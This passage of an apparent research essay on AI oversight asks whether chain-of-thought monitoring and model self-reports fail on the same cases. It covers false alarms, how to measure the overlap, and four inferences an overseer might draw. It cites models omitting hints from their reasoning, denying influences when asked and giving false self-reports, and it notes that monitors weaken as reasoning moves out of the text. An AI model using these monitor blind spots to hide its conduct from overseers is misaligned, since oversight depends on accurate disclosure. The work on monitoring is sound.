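This is the main practical reason to care whether chain-of-thought faithfulness and introspective accuracy are one problem. If the same fault keeps a fact out of both the chain of thought and the reply, the two failures will tend to occur in the same cases. If the faults are separate, asking the model is more likely to reveal what reading the chain of thought missed. Separate faults can still coincide, though, because subtle misconduct may be hard for a reader to notice in the text and hard for the model to recognise in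 itself. The overlap that matters is also between incidents in a single model. Even if models with more faithful chains of thought tended to give better self-reports, asking a particular model might still catch half of what reading missed.

Young's comparison of models' thinking with their final answers gives a rough real example. The thinking left out the hint in 12.3% of cases, and the answer left it out in 67.2%. Both left it out in 11.8% of cases, compared with about 8.3% if the omissions had been independent and a maximum possible 12.3%, so someone who had read the thinking gained almost nothing by reading the answer too. But the models were answering the original question, and asking them directly about the hint might have revealed more.

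How the overseer asks can also change the overlap. A reply that only repeats the chain of thought gives the overseer no new information, so deleting the chain of thought before asking would make the reply a more independent source, though possibly a worse one. Guan and colleagues instead asked models follow-up questions, gave the monitor the chains of thought that the models wrote while answering, and found that this improved monitorability. This is encouraging for using both sources, but the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from any self-knowledge in the reply.

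A second source can also add false alarms. Suppose reading the chain of thought and asking the model each wrongly flag 5% of innocent cases, and the overseer investigates whenever either one does. The overseer will then investigate about 10% of innocent cases if the errors are independent, but only 5% if they overlap completely. More overlap therefore means fewer false alarms, but it also means the second source catches less of the misconduct that the first one misses.

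An overseer could measure the overlap for a particular model by setting up cases where they know it misbehaved and counting how often each method fails. With 100 cases, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish independent failures from complete overlap. Taylor lists research into which monitoring methods fail together among the most worthwhile work. The cases would have to resemble real misconduct, because a model might admit to a staged offence but be unable to recognise a real one.

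### Four inferences

Without such a measurement, an overseer may be tempted to judge one source by how well the other has worked. The overseer could do this in four ways, and how reasonable each is depends on whether the model needs written reasoning for the behaviour in question.

| Inference | Behaviour needs written reasoning | Behaviour doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought revealed it, so the model will report it when asked | Only for what the text contains | Only for what the text contains |
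| The chain of thought didn't reveal it, so the model won't report it | Unknown | No |
| The model reported it accurately, so the chain of thought will reveal it | No, though there is another reason to expect this | No |
| The model failed to report it, so the chain of thought won't reveal it | No | Weakly |

**From a revealing chain of thought to an accurate report.** A model that wrote "I'll return the right output for those three dates" can reread the sentence and repeat it, whether or not it needed to write it. Whether it will is a matter of honesty, since models sometimes mention a hint in their thinking but leave it out of their answers. A revealing chain of thought doesn't show that the model can accurately report anything it left unwritten, because a model can follow its written steps without being able to introspect.

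**From an omission in the chain of thought to a failed report.** Chains of thought often omit simple influences such as a hint, so an omission is weak evidence about what the model could report if asked. Qwen3-8B, for example, learned to predict the effect of removing a hint without writing any reasoning. A monitor's failure to find something is more alarming when the model must have worked it out in writing. The monitor may be weak, or training may have penalised the model for mentioning it, as happened by accident in Google's small training run. Nobody has published what that model would have said if asked.

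**From an accurate report to a revealing chain of thought.** Answering a question about an influence is easier than mentioning it unprompted, as Karvonen and colleagues found with the smaller model they trained, so an accurate report is a poor reason to expect the chain of thought to disclose the influence. When the behaviour needs written reasoning, that need is a better reason to expect that reasoning in the text, and it doesn't depend on what the model can report.

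Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the one when adding is no reason to distrust a long calculation or complicated plan that it has to write down. An overseer who stopped reading a model's chains of thought because of a bad self-report would lose good evidence.

If a model can't identify a simple influence when asked directly, that is weak evidence that its chain of thought will omit the influence too, since the model seems unlikely to mention it unprompted. But the overseer should try other wordings of the question before relying on this evidence, because the model may tend to deny influences only when questioned, as Gemma 3 27B seems to.

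Overseers may have to rely more on the right-hand column. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, partly because they are getting better at reasoning without them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. As more behaviour stops needing written reasoning, overseers who read the chain of thought will probably miss more of that behaviour, and they will have to test separately whether asking the model can reveal what they missed.
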